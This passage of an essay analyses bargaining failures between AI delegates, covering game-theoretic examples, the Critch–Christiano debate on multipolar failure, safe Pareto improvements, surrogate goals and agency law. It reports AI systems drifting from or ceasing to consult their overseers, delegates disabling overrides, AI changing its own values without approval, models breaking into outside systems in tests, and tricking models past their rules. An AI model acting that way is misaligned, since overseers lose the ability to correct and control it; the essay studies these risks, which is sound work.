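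Other causes can link the two failures even more closely. A delegate that has misread its principal may describe the dispute so badly that the principal approves the wrong action. If A has disabled its override to make a demand believable, that decision both creates the risk of incompatible commitments and prevents A from correcting them. Consultation would then fail every time the demands clashed, so the risk of both failures occurring together would be the full 10%.

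A developer could reduce the 6% joint risk by making bargaining errors rarer or by making consultation work when they occur, but not by improving consultation in routine disputes. If consultation failed in 30% of the cases with bargaining errors instead of 60%, the joint risk would halve to 3%. Tests therefore need to combine the conditions that cause errors with those that make asking difficult. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed a similar combination. None of its security exercises gave a model both mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and no permitted way to finish the task.

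## Would capable aligned systems avoid conflict on their own?

The delegates in the examples so far bluffed, bound themselves too early and made promises that nobody could check. Much more capable delegates might do none of this. If so, intent alignment and ordinary progress in AI would together remove most unendorsed conflict, and separate research on bargaining between AI systems would be unnecessary. Clifton and colleagues reject this view, but Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, have defended something close to it.

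### What very capable delegates could do

Unlike a state's leaders, an AI system could let its rival inspect a copy of itself. Clifton counts this as a reason for optimism, because the rival could keep inspecting the copy until it was satisfied that it understood which commitments the original had made.

The two sides could also stop relying on each other's delegates and build a new AI system whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". In the dispute where A attacks because B, once stronger, would keep the 30 it had promised, the two could write the division of 40 and 60 into this joint successor, check its design and put the prize under its control. B's own delegate would then have nothing to withhold. But B would also have to give up the means of taking the prize back by force, because otherwise it could attack the successor.

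*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* holds that only democratic procedures can finally settle such conflicts, because the people affected must endorse the process and respect the outcome. This claim is too broad, since two firms could build a joint successor without a vote. It is more plausible for conflicts between states, because if citizens later rejected a treaty, a successor that reliably enforced it would enforce it against them too.

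Bargaining could also become almost free. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) builds on Ronald Coase's 1937 insight that the costs of using markets shape how people organise economic activity. These costs include learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, all of which AI agents could do very cheaply. Agents could also lower the cost of finding out what people want and enforcing contracts, which would make some market designs practical that once looked good only in theory.

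In the dispute over the prize worth 100, peace saves the two sides 40 in total. If envoys, lawyers and inspectors cost each side 15, only 10 of that saving is left. If they cost each side more than 20, fighting is cheaper than settling. Delegates that could bargain at almost no cost would preserve nearly all of the 40.

However, high bargaining costs did not cause the fights in the earlier examples, where talking was free but A still gambled on a demand of 90 and two demands for 60 still clashed. Cheaper enforcement would help more, but Shahidi and colleagues focus on digital markets and set aside AI systems that far surpass people. They also warn that the overall result may be poor even when everyone has good reason to use an agent, particularly if agents harm others, serve their principals imperfectly or have unequal information. Rivals in a dispute nearly always harm each other, and they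 often have unequal information.

They also expect the complexity of people's preferences to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents. A home seller mostly trades price against speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, and small errors in describing so many preferences can spread. A principal's preferences about a war probably resemble the buyer's. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a companion chapter, concludes that the outcome of such an economy is a design choice that depends on the mechanisms, infrastructure and institutions people develop. On that view, capable agents would not produce a good outcome by themselves.

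The most persuasive argument for optimism is that an intent-aligned delegate that foresees a ruinous war should warn its principal, and that the warning has the most effect when the war would be worst. If a fight in the demand game is worth −950 to each side, and both sides correctly judge how often the other demands 60, then in the symmetric equilibrium each demands 60 only 1% of the time. Their demands therefore clash in one of every 10,000 disputes on average, compared with a quarter of disputes when a fight was worth 30.

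This calculation requires both sides to have accurate beliefs, which excellent forecasters might have. It is also less reassuring about moderately wasteful fights, because a principal may learn the odds and still take the risk.

Recent tests give some support to the view that capable aligned systems would avoid conflict on their own. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the most capable models wasted the least. But the models in that game could not attack each other. In Payne's nuclear simulations, which allowed attacks, at least one side used nuclear weapons in nearly every game.

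### An automated chief executive that stops checking in

Researchers argued about this question in 2021, before such tests existed. That March, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction although no single person or system causes it.

In the main story, the "Production Web", companies buy software that does their managers' work. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the others follow. The automated companies trade with one another faster than regulators can track, and eventually need nothing from companies outside their network. Their goods are so cheap that it is hard to make a legal case against the companies. By the time people realise that these companies do not serve their long-term interests, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies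 then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and with banks that automate to avoid falling behind. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives them all. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to continue whichever people or systems carry out its steps. He therefore doubts that aligning or shutting down one system or company would be enough. He also wants to reduce the pressure and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

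A shorter story, "Flash War", is about two countries that monitor each other's weapons and threaten to annihilate any attacker. One country's monitoring system malfunctions and triggers a war that kills everyone. In one version the retaliation is automatic, and in the other, human operators with public orders to retaliate act on the false alarm. Having a person in the loop therefore gives little protection if that person is already committed to responding as the automatic system would.

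In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would maximise production. He thought an aligned chief executive would surely discuss the situation openly with the board.

Critch replied with a more detailed case:

1. An automated chief executive meets its board regularly, and the board's corrections keep it close to what the board wants.
2. The board finds that these meetings make the company slow and uncompetitive.
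3. The chief executive warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well without the meetings. The board tells it to go ahead anyway.
4. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to strike a deal.

Critch described this chief executive as highly aligned because it follows the board's instruction to go faster. He attributed the failure to the bargaining between companies.

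Christiano replied that the system was misaligned. In his view, an AI that keeps its principal content with each decision while drifting further from what the principal really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. But he agreed that an aligned system does not automatically succeed at bargaining.

The two descriptions fit different systems. If the chief executive still tries to do what the board wants, and decides less well only because it hears from the board less often, it is intent-aligned by Christiano's own definition, like the assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. If it knows that the board would hate the result and carries on anyway, it is misaligned. The ending of the Production Web supports Christiano, because a system able to run an economy would almost certainly notice that its shareholders were running out of oxygen. The loss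 of the check-ins supports Critch, because each board approves it for the same reason that each principal in the Prisoner's Dilemma approves defection.

### What they disagreed about

Part of the argument was about the word "aligned". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought Christiano was treating it as yes-or-no. He considered it unsafe to round numbers very close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If a board kept 99.99% of its influence at each step, it would have only 37% left after 10,000 steps, although no single step would look alarming.

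This arithmetic assumes that the losses accumulate and nobody corrects them. Critch acknowledged that Christiano might instead expect a sufficiently well-aligned system to become better aligned over time, but he doubted that this would happen reliably. Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the systems in the story were very misaligned on any scale, because they knew they could have done much better for their principals and didn't care.

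They disagreed more deeply about how much a company or country would have to give up to keep serving people. Christiano thought the amount was tiny. If everyone else saved 99% of their income and he saved 95%, he estimated that his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, his share would fall by closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

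Critch accepted that supporting people would be a small burden in the long run, but he worried about small advantages early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A more ruthless business culture develops inside one of them and makes it more productive, and the other allows the same thing to keep up. Each change is too small to make the leaders negotiate. Christiano asked why the ruthless group would pull ahead if its AI was aligned with it, and why its members would cooperate across borders better than anyone else. Critch pointed to the speed and creativity with which automated companies could make deals, but Christiano had asked for a concrete example of such cooperation and did not get one that settled the matter.

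Another participant suggested that the difference might depend on how hard check-ins are. If a small team could complete one in a couple of days, a system that went without them would start off only slightly misaligned. If each one took a large share of the effort spent training the system, Christiano's description would fit better.

Shulman doubted the stories because few parties would have to agree. He put the economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. These powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If alignment worked well enough that AI advisers did not lie to their principals about the danger, governments would learn of it in time. They could then force a slowdown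 and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He noted that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century. Shulman granted that even with aligned advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. A leader who hears an accurate warning and takes the risk anyway may well have endorsed it, in which case the resulting war would not count as unendorsed.

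Another participant then rewrote Flash War so that nobody lies or knowingly takes an enormous risk. Leaders wrongly believe that their AI systems are extremely good at military decisions. The systems are mostly intent-aligned but poor at this task, and in good faith they persuade the leaders to approve hair-trigger commitments. Something sets off the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

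Shulman found it implausible that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand so much power to such incompetent systems. He also expected an AI powerful enough for that role to forecast the risk reasonably well. The other participant replied that leaders might see the systems excel at other tasks and assume they were just as good at this one, much as governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies. Such a mistake is easy to imagine given Payne's simulations, in which GPT-5.2 looked restrained except when a scenario had a deadline.

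Shulman's argument therefore holds only if an AI's skill at bargaining, or at least at predicting its own failures, keeps up with its power to do harm. One contributor to the discussion argued that if an AI plans by predicting what a well-informed person would approve of, its bargaining should improve along with its other abilities. Systems that bargained badly would also tend to be worse at acquiring resources, and so less dangerous.

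### Why assurance may come too late

Clifton doubts that these abilities will improve together, because AI systems may become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can give assurances. In the meantime, they might be little better than people at proving their resolve or making binding promises.

This matters more the longer the interval lasts. Suppose A and B face a 20% chance each year of a dispute that leads to a fight unless they can make promises they can both check. If their delegates gain the power to fight three years before they can make such promises, the chance of at least one fight is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the interval is one year, the chance is 20%.

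Clifton presents this order only as a possibility, but the Claude models that broke into outside organisations' systems are a partial precedent. Anthropic had trouble establishing what those models had believed, and a rival with less access would have found it even harder to verify what such a model would do.

An AI that could make itself more transparent might also be unwilling to pause to do so. Suppose redesigning a delegate takes a year, and a side that pauses alone falls behind, so its chance of winning a fight drops from 0.5 to 0.3. If A pauses alone, its share in a peaceful split must lie between 10 and 50, and settling at the midpoint gives it 30. If both sides pause, they split the prize evenly. If neither pauses, their opaque delegates fight 30% of the time and split the prize evenly otherwise, so each side averages 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 44.

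| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A carries on** | 70, 30 | 44, 44 |

Each side does better by not pausing, whatever the other does, so this is another Prisoner's Dilemma. A binding promise to pause together would solve it, but the two sides cannot make one until they have paused for the redesign. An outside inspector could solve this problem if both sides trusted it. A much faster redesign could too, because a side that paused alone would fall less far behind.

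Some facts may remain too complex to verify even with unlimited time to redesign. Clifton's example is a meeting between advanced AI civilisations in the far future. Their willingness to fight may depend on factors so hard to summarise that each side could discover it only by running expensive simulations of how the other would act in many situations. If the simulations cost each side more than 20, they use up everything that peace would have saved. Clifton adds that it may be hard to verify that a civilisation has disclosed its real information. This limit is more speculative than the problem of timing, and applies least to the fairly simple disputes that early delegates are likely to face.

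Commitments could still clash even with perfect transparency, as they did for the two scheduling assistants. Clifton also warns that partial improvements in disclosure and commitment could increase the conflicts that come from hidden information and broken promises, even if perfect disclosure and commitment would eliminate them.

His own analysis supports much of the optimists' case, though. If agents could disclose everything and commit to anything, coordination failure would be the only serious cause of costly conflict left on his list. He mentions two other possibilities but considers them unlikely. Agents might settle on a bad equilibrium when a better one was available, or an agent might refuse to cooperate because it feared an opponent that punishes conditional cooperators but merely defects against an agent that always defects.

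### Leaving the problem to future AI assistants

If aligned AI systems will soon do research much faster than people, people could leave the study of AI conflict to them. Shulman made a version of this argument in 2021. He expected that smart aligned systems could do the technical work on interactions between AI systems, and he thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing AI.

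Clifton and colleagues conceded much of this objection in the last post of their Center on Long-Term Risk sequence. They agreed that intent-aligned assistants may be able to do much of the research that people would otherwise do now. They concluded that researchers should give low priority to questions that can probably wait, and think instead about how to use such assistants to reduce the risk of conflict.

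A question can wait only if nobody has to make an irreversible choice that depends on the answer. Suppose that in March A's first delegate binds itself to demanding 60, and in June A's research assistants work out why that was a mistake. Their work comes too late to undo the commitment. Early teams of people and aligned AI systems therefore need a starting point good enough that they avoid catastrophic commitments and their later thinking improves instead of going astray. Clifton does not expect them to solve every hard problem in bargaining theory.

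The assistants may also have the weakness they are supposed to fix. An assistant that has misread how A wants to reason about disputes will carry that mistake into its research, and A needs a way to tell whether its bargaining advice is good. The participant who rewrote Flash War made the related point that leaders might be able to judge their systems' competence only because earlier research on cooperation had produced suitable simulations and ways of examining how the systems think about other AI systems.

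Christiano's reasons for starting work on alignment early apply here too. Few people were working on it, so each could make a large proportional difference. A new field is hard to expand quickly, and if AI progressed rapidly, people who hadn't worked out what to do in advance could have too little time. Christiano gave these reasons in defence of alignment research, though, and was sceptical of most of the technical work on cooperation that Critch favoured. He thought coordination between reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like coordination between people, so improving existing human institutions would generally be more valuable. Critch thought coordination between AI systems was a different kind of problem, and that new technical ideas could also help human institutions.

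Some researchers who study bargaining between AI systems already plan to delegate open conceptual questions to AI models as the models improve, and they want benchmarks that measure how well models do this kind of research. Proofs about disclosure schemes are good candidates for delegation because other people and systems can check them. Before deploying the first AI delegates, principals have to decide whether to let them make irreversible commitments, so that decision is a poor candidate.

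## What can be built into delegates besides obedience

Suppose A and B foresee that their delegates may both bind themselves to demanding 60, and want to make such a clash less harmful. They agree to settle clashing demands by a contest instead of a fight. Each side still has an even chance of winning the prize worth 100, but loses 5 from the contest itself instead of the 20 it would lose from fighting. A clash then leaves each side with 45 on average instead of 30.

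This looks like a pure gain, but delegates that respond to the new payoff will cancel it out. As before, let *q* be the chance, in the view of A's delegate, that B will demand 60. A's delegate now expects

- 45*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 − 15*q* from demanding 60
- 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 10*q* from demanding 40

Demanding 60 is better by 10 − 5*q*, which is positive for any *q*. B's delegate reasons the same way, so the two clash every time and each principal averages 45. They already averaged 45 in the symmetric equilibrium of the original demand game, where they fought a quarter of the time. The contest leaves A worse off if B would otherwise have yielded. A would have received 60, but B now prefers a clash worth 45 to a share of 40, so A gets 45.

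The gain is safe only if both delegates bargain as though the payoff from a clash were still 30, so that they make the same demands as before. If they still clash a quarter of the time, each principal averages 48.75, and neither is worse off in any single case.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced this kind of arrangement in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with a story about two countries that both claim a desert containing oil. Each country chooses whether to arm and whether to demand the desert. The table shows the payoffs when both make the same choice about arming.

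| | Both armed | Both unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one country arms, it invades and gets 5, while the other gets −5. The improvement works as follows.

1. By default, each country tells its delegate to do the best it can. Staying unarmed is always worse than arming and making no demand, so both delegates arm. If both also demand the desert, there is a war.
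2. The countries instead tell their delegates to stay unarmed, and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were worth −5 to each side, like a war.
3. The delegates now face a game with the same payoffs as the armed one, so they should play it in the same way. They both demand the desert whenever both would have demanded it before.
4. The war has become a harmless quarrel between two unarmed leaders, which is really worth 1 to each country. Every other outcome pays what it did before.

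Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other's giving the same one. Otherwise, one could arm and take 5 from an unarmed rival.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off however the delegates would have played. Let Γ be the original game, Γ′ the game under the new instructions, and Π the outcome that the delegates reach in a given game. The change is safe if, for every principal *i*,

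*u*<sub>i</sub>(Π(Γ′)) ≥ *u*<sub>i</sub>(Π(Γ)) with certainty

The payoffs here are the principals' real ones, not those that the delegates pursue. Nobody has to estimate how likely a clash is.

Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions about delegates. The first is that delegates never choose an action if another is better whatever the rival does, and that removing the worse action would not change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is reasonable for a delegate that really pursues the payoffs it is given, but it would fail for one that only pretends to dislike a harmless quarrel, because that delegate would demand the desert more often.

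A and B could avoid all this by agreeing on an even split, but they may not both want one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that each side may expect the other to back down. If A and B both expect to get 60, neither will accept 50. Each also has a reason to claim it expects 60 even if it doesn't. A safe improvement avoids this dispute because each side gains or breaks even, whichever is right. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the choice between sets of rules when nobody can predict which equilibrium the players will reach.

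An arrangement can be better than the default but worse than another option. For example, a principal that is confident its rival will yield might prefer to spend its effort on making its demand firmer. Caspar Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for safe improvements.

### Improvements that need no pretence

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found arrangements in which the delegates can pursue their principals' real payoffs. Each delegate chooses a token, for instance by writing a choice on paper, and the principals commit in advance to the outcome of each pair of tokens.

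Their example is a version of Chicken in which a crash gives both drivers −9, two swerves give both 3, and a lone swerver gets 1 while the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and itself 0. It would never choose to do this, but the total payoff of 8 is higher than that of any other outcome. The drivers can commit to using this option and sharing the 8 through payments, so that every original payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. A crash now gives each driver −2 instead of −9, a lone swerver gets 3 instead of 1, and no original payoff falls. The drivers' incentives stay the same because all the payoffs changed by the same rule.

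This method cannot help A and B by itself. The payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 all come from outcomes that divide the full 100, so no rule can raise one side's payoff there without lowering the other's. A rule of this form that does not change those three payoffs cannot change the payoff of 30 from a clash either.

For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside bettor. Suppose A and B commit never to fight, and sell the bettor a contract that pays 40 if their delegates' token demands clash. If clashes happen a quarter of the time, a fair price is 10, which A and B share equally. After a clash, they split the prize evenly and pay the bettor, which leaves each with 50 + 5 − 20 = 35, exactly 5 more than a fight would have. Each also gets exactly 5 more in every other case, so the delegates have no new reason to demand 60, and each principal's average rises from 45 to 50.

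The bettor needs a good estimate of how often the delegates will clash, and must trust that A and B have not secretly agreed to avoid a clash and keep the bettor's 10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that improvements with an outside bettor exist in nearly every game whose total payoff can vary. In their tests on randomly generated games, payments between the players also made safe improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did. The tests do not measure how often real disputes would allow such improvements.

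### Aiming threats at something harmless

Telling both delegates to treat a mild contest as a costly fight is close to giving each a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal given to an AI so that others threaten that goal instead of what the principal values. In Clifton's example, the AI treats a threat to simulate clouds like a threat against its overseer's real values.

Suppose B threatens to destroy something worth 50 to A unless A hands over 20. B would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, and A's delegate gives in to such threats half the time. Now suppose A's delegate dislikes simulated clouds as much as losing the thing worth 50, and B would lose only 9 by simulating them.

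| Target of B's threat | A's average loss | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Something A values | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 | 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Simulated clouds | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 | 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 |

B prefers to threaten the clouds, and A is much better off. The surrogate goal removes the damage from threats that B carries out, but it does not stop extortion, because A still gives in as often as before.

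B will make its threat about clouds only if it believes the delegate really has the new goal. It has good reason to doubt this, because A does not care about clouds and would do best if the delegate ignored the threat once B had switched targets. If B thinks the delegate will give in to such a threat only 40% of the time, it expects 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 9 = 2.6 from making it, and goes back to threatening what A values.

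The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that the target can make up for a rival's doubts by responding to surrogate threats that take far fewer resources to carry out. If simulating the clouds lowered B's payoff by only 2, B would expect a payoff of 6.8 despite its doubts. But such threats can also attract rivals that would otherwise have left A alone. A rival that expected A to give in just 20% of the time would lose 4 on average by making the original threat, but would gain 2.4 by threatening the clouds. The savings in resources must therefore be large enough to overcome B's doubts without making extortion worthwhile for other rivals.

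Inspecting the delegate's goals could remove the doubts more directly. But B would also have to know that A cannot overrule the delegate, so a surrogate goal can require A to give up the control it would need to correct a mistake.

The order of decisions matters too. If A first decides how tough its delegate will be, knowing that threats will later target clouds, it can choose a reckless policy at no risk to itself. B can foresee this and refuse to target clouds. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so that the agent choosing the policy cares about the threats.

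Ordinary safety rules could accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a war that kills everyone who could approve, leaving the AI unable to adopt a surrogate goal for later disputes. It proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human, and expects the added risk of misalignment to be minimal. That seems optimistic unless the exception is very precise, because a misaligned AI could present another change of values as a surrogate goal.

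### Whether each side would agree to take part

An arrangement can benefit both sides and still fail because one of them refuses to join. A may fear that B will bargain harder if B knows that A will accept a contest instead of a fight. DiGiovanni and colleagues examined when principals would join out of self-interest, even if they have mistaken beliefs about each other. Their solution is a renegotiation program, which A's delegate could run as follows.

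1. It starts with a default policy, such as demanding 60.
2. It reads B's program to check whether that is a renegotiation program too.
3. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
4. If the result would be wasteful, and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out its part of that improvement.
5. In all other cases, it follows its default.

Renegotiation can improve an outcome without making it peaceful. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Through their renegotiation programs, the AIs keep these demands but agree that, after a clash, both will attempt a takeover without using the device.

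DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding renegotiation never lowers a principal's expected payoff if the principal is certain that rivals won't punish it for doing so. If the two sides' proposals match, the principal does at least as well as it would have without renegotiation. If they don't match, both sides act as they would have anyway. The result also requires the principal to choose renegotiation when it expects the same payoff either way.

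The assumption about punishment may fail if B cannot study A's program in detail and responds only to a crude sign, such as whether A uses renegotiation at all. B might then treat every rival that uses renegotiation as willing to concede, and demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this among the objections it still has to examine.

### The lowest payoff that renegotiation can secure

Matching proposals can also be difficult. If A proposes to settle clashes by giving itself 55 and B 45, and B proposes the reverse, their demands are incompatible again. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both sides.

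They show that under similar assumptions, each side will be willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. This payoff, called the Pareto meet minimum, is the lowest a side receives in any efficient, or Pareto-optimal, outcome. In the demand game, the efficient outcomes are the 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60 splits and lotteries between them. Each side receives at least 40 in all of these, so each would get at least 40 from a clash instead of 30.

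This guarantee is most valuable when a fight would be catastrophic, because the minimum would still be 40 even if a fight were worth −950 to each side. But the minimum depends on which outcomes are possible. If A and B could divide the prize in any proportion, one efficient outcome would give A everything and B nothing, so the minimum would be 0. A minimum of 0 is far better than a fight worth −950, but it doesn't help when a fight is worth 30. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that, in general, no more than this minimum can be guaranteed.

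The guaranteed minimum removes a rival's reason to yield, although it is supposed to be safe to offer because it gives the rival no more than conceding would. In the demand game, B gets 40 either by yielding to a demand for 60 or from the guarantee after a clash. If A demands 60 with probability *q*, demanding 60 is worth 60 − 20*q* to B and demanding 40 is worth 50 − 10*q*. The first is never lower, so B risks nothing by demanding 60.

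The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this weakness in the published program and wants to make the offer conditional. A would guarantee the minimum only to a rival whose demands are no higher than they would have been without the guarantee. There are at least two ways to define that condition. Under participation independence, A's delegate makes the same demand whether or not B takes part in the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that B would not take part. A delegate that always demands 60, but would have demanded 50 if it had expected B to stay out, meets the first standard but not the second. If B stays out, the extra 10 could cause a real fight.

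Both standards concern what a delegate would have done in a situation that never arose. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can check this by reading each other's code exactly, and that both sides submit their programs simultaneously and know all the payoffs. They leave relaxing these conditions to later work. Their result is good evidence that self-interest need not prevent a safe improvement, but today's language models are too opaque to meet the conditions.

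### Second chances and early commitments

One simpler safeguard, which Clifton suggested, is to hold further rounds of bargaining when demands clash. Delegates would not need to read each other's code so closely. If a second round always produced an even split, each delegate would get 50 after a clash. Both would then demand 60 every time, but this would do no harm because they would still end up with an even split.

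A less reliable second round can make matters worse. Suppose it fails with probability *s*, and failure leads to a fight. A clash is then worth 50 − 20*s* to each side. If *s* is below 0.5, demanding 60 is better whatever the rival does.

| Chance that the second round fails | How often the delegates fight | Average for each principal |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 25% | 45 |
| 10% | 10% | 48 |
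| 25% | 25% | 45 |
| 40% | 40% | 42 |

A and B gain from the fallback only if it fails less than a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the extra clashes it encourages outweigh the fights it prevents. The delegates can avoid these extra clashes by choosing their first demands as though there were no second round, just as they had to ignore the less damaging contest.

A delegate can also respond to an unfair demand in a way that doesn't reward it but leaves room for agreement. Suppose A's delegate considers 50 fair, B demands 60, and B would get 30 from a fight. If A's delegate accepts the remaining 40 with probability 0.6 and fights otherwise, B expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48, less than if it had asked for 50. B therefore has no reason to exaggerate, and if it sincerely believes it deserves 60, the two will still settle more often than not. Some fights will still happen, but this policy is gentler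 than that of the AGIs that went to war over slightly different definitions of bullying.

Clifton suggests collecting such ideas in an "overseer's manual", which would describe the kinds of reasoning about commitments that people supervising an intent-aligned AI should encourage or discourage. For A's delegate, it might require a human to review any binding demand made before B's demand is known, and to check whether the delegate has included a fallback. It might also list "commit now, before the others do" as a reason to stop and consult.

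A manual that forbade early commitments would let B commit first. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that training against commitments in general could delay the ones that make safe improvements possible. It therefore plans to test models for narrower mistakes, such as making an irreversible commitment, even at a user's request, without considering a safer alternative. Its researchers' informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe improvements, even when given a lot of background material. This gives overseers a reason not to leave the decision to the delegate.

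### When a little more commitment power is worse

Nearly all these designs need delegates that can make binding promises and check each other's promises. But, as Clifton warned, partial progress towards this could make conflict worse.

Suppose B threatens to destroy something worth 50 to A unless A's delegate hands over 20. B can bind itself to carry out the threat, but the delegate can verify this commitment only with probability *v*. If the delegate can verify it, it hands over the 20. If not, it refuses, and B has to carry out the threat and loses 10. B's expected gain is 20*v* − 10(1 − *v*) = 30*v* − 10, so making the threat is worthwhile only if *v* is above one third.

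| Chance that A can verify | Does B make the threat? | Average value destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0 |
| 50% | Yes | 0.5 × (50 + 10) = 30 |
| 100% | Yes | 0 |

When *v* is 20%, B does not bother to make a commitment. At 100%, A always pays, so A loses 20 to B but nothing is destroyed. The damage is greatest in between, where commitments are credible enough to tempt B but not to convince A every time. A developer that raised *v* from 20% to 50% would therefore improve the commitment device but make the situation more dangerous.

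The same ability to make commitments could let A and B keep a peace agreement, so research on commitment is not a mistake. But the danger is a reason to start with the kinds of commitment that are useful only for cooperation. For example, developers could let a delegate sign agreements that take effect only once both sides accept them, but not let it bind itself to a threat.

### Giving the delegate duties to other people

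The designs so far keep the delegate working for its own principal. A more ambitious proposal, societal alignment, would instead have an AI follow values that a society has settled through democratic deliberation, and accept the decisions of human institutions when those values conflict. Legislatures and courts already settle many such values and conflicts, so law is a natural place for the AI to find these values.

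Supporters of this approach also argue that solving intent alignment first could make societal alignment harder to introduce later. People who already had powerful, obedient AI systems would lose power by accepting systems that answered to everyone, so they would have a reason to resist. The approach could prevent some wars that better bargaining would not, including wars that a ruler fully endorses. But it works by making the delegate disobey, so A would have to accept a delegate that may refuse even A's considered orders.

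It works best when A and B are subject to the same law. If they are firms in one country, their delegates can follow the same statutes and accept the same court's ruling. If they are states, each delegate may follow the values of its own society, and both societies may believe the prize is rightfully theirs. The delegates would then be less willing to compromise than delegates that only sought a large share.

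A more modest approach would keep the principal in charge but give the delegate duties to the people on the other side. Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, look for such duties in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. They argue that computer scientists have mostly considered two parties, the agent and whoever gives it its objective, while the law also protects the third party that deals with the agent. Three of these protections would matter to B.

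- *Disclosure.* An agent that reveals whom it represents drops out of the resulting contract, which then binds its principal and the third party. An agent that hides its principal can be liable itself.
- *Apparent authority.* If A gives B good reason to think that its agent may make a deal, A can be bound by the deal even if it secretly told the agent not to make it.
- *Warranty of authority.* If an agent exceeds its authority and B suffers a loss as a result, B can sue the agent.

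These rules make settlements more reliable where courts can enforce them. They would help B trust an even split that A's delegate offered. But the last rule depends on penalties that an AI does not face, so the liability would have to fall on its principal or developer. Riedl and Desai write about online commerce, and they only predict that courts will borrow from agency law.

Agency law would let A's delegate demand 90 and risk a fight, as long as the fight was lawful. It also requires loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit within the law. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI told to buy a record player for under $500. It passes over the cheapest seller for one that opposes animal cruelty, because its training gave it that value. They consider this a possible breach of loyalty, even though the user got the record player within budget. A delegate that gave up part of A's share out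 of concern for B might breach loyalty in the same way.

AI developers also set rules for whose wishes their models put first. Riedl and Desai describe the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior. Under its chain of command, models follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and finally the spec's other guidelines. In one example, an assistant working for a seller declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe the seller's own. So a model does not always put its user's interests first. Riedl and Desai find that the industry's usual standards of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness focus on the user and do not yet cover disclosure to third parties.

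### What principals would lose, and when they would switch

A principal may reject a considerate delegate because it wins less for the principal. When A did not know how much a fight would harm B, demanding 90 instead of 55 raised A's average payoff by 11 and lowered B's by 21. A delegate that gave B's losses more than about half the weight of A's would ask for 55. This would prevent the fights, but A might look for a more obedient system that would demand 90.

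A principal that wanted a delegate without built-in values could probably find one. Riedl and Desai point out that malicious users can run models without alignment training, or try to trick a trained model into ignoring its rules. Both take skill or money, which would deter a shopper more than a state preparing for war. If only the more scrupulous principals kept considerate delegates, less scrupulous rivals could exploit those principals. Even principals that wanted to follow shared values might disagree about what those values are, and Riedl and Desai note that AI developers have reached no consensus.

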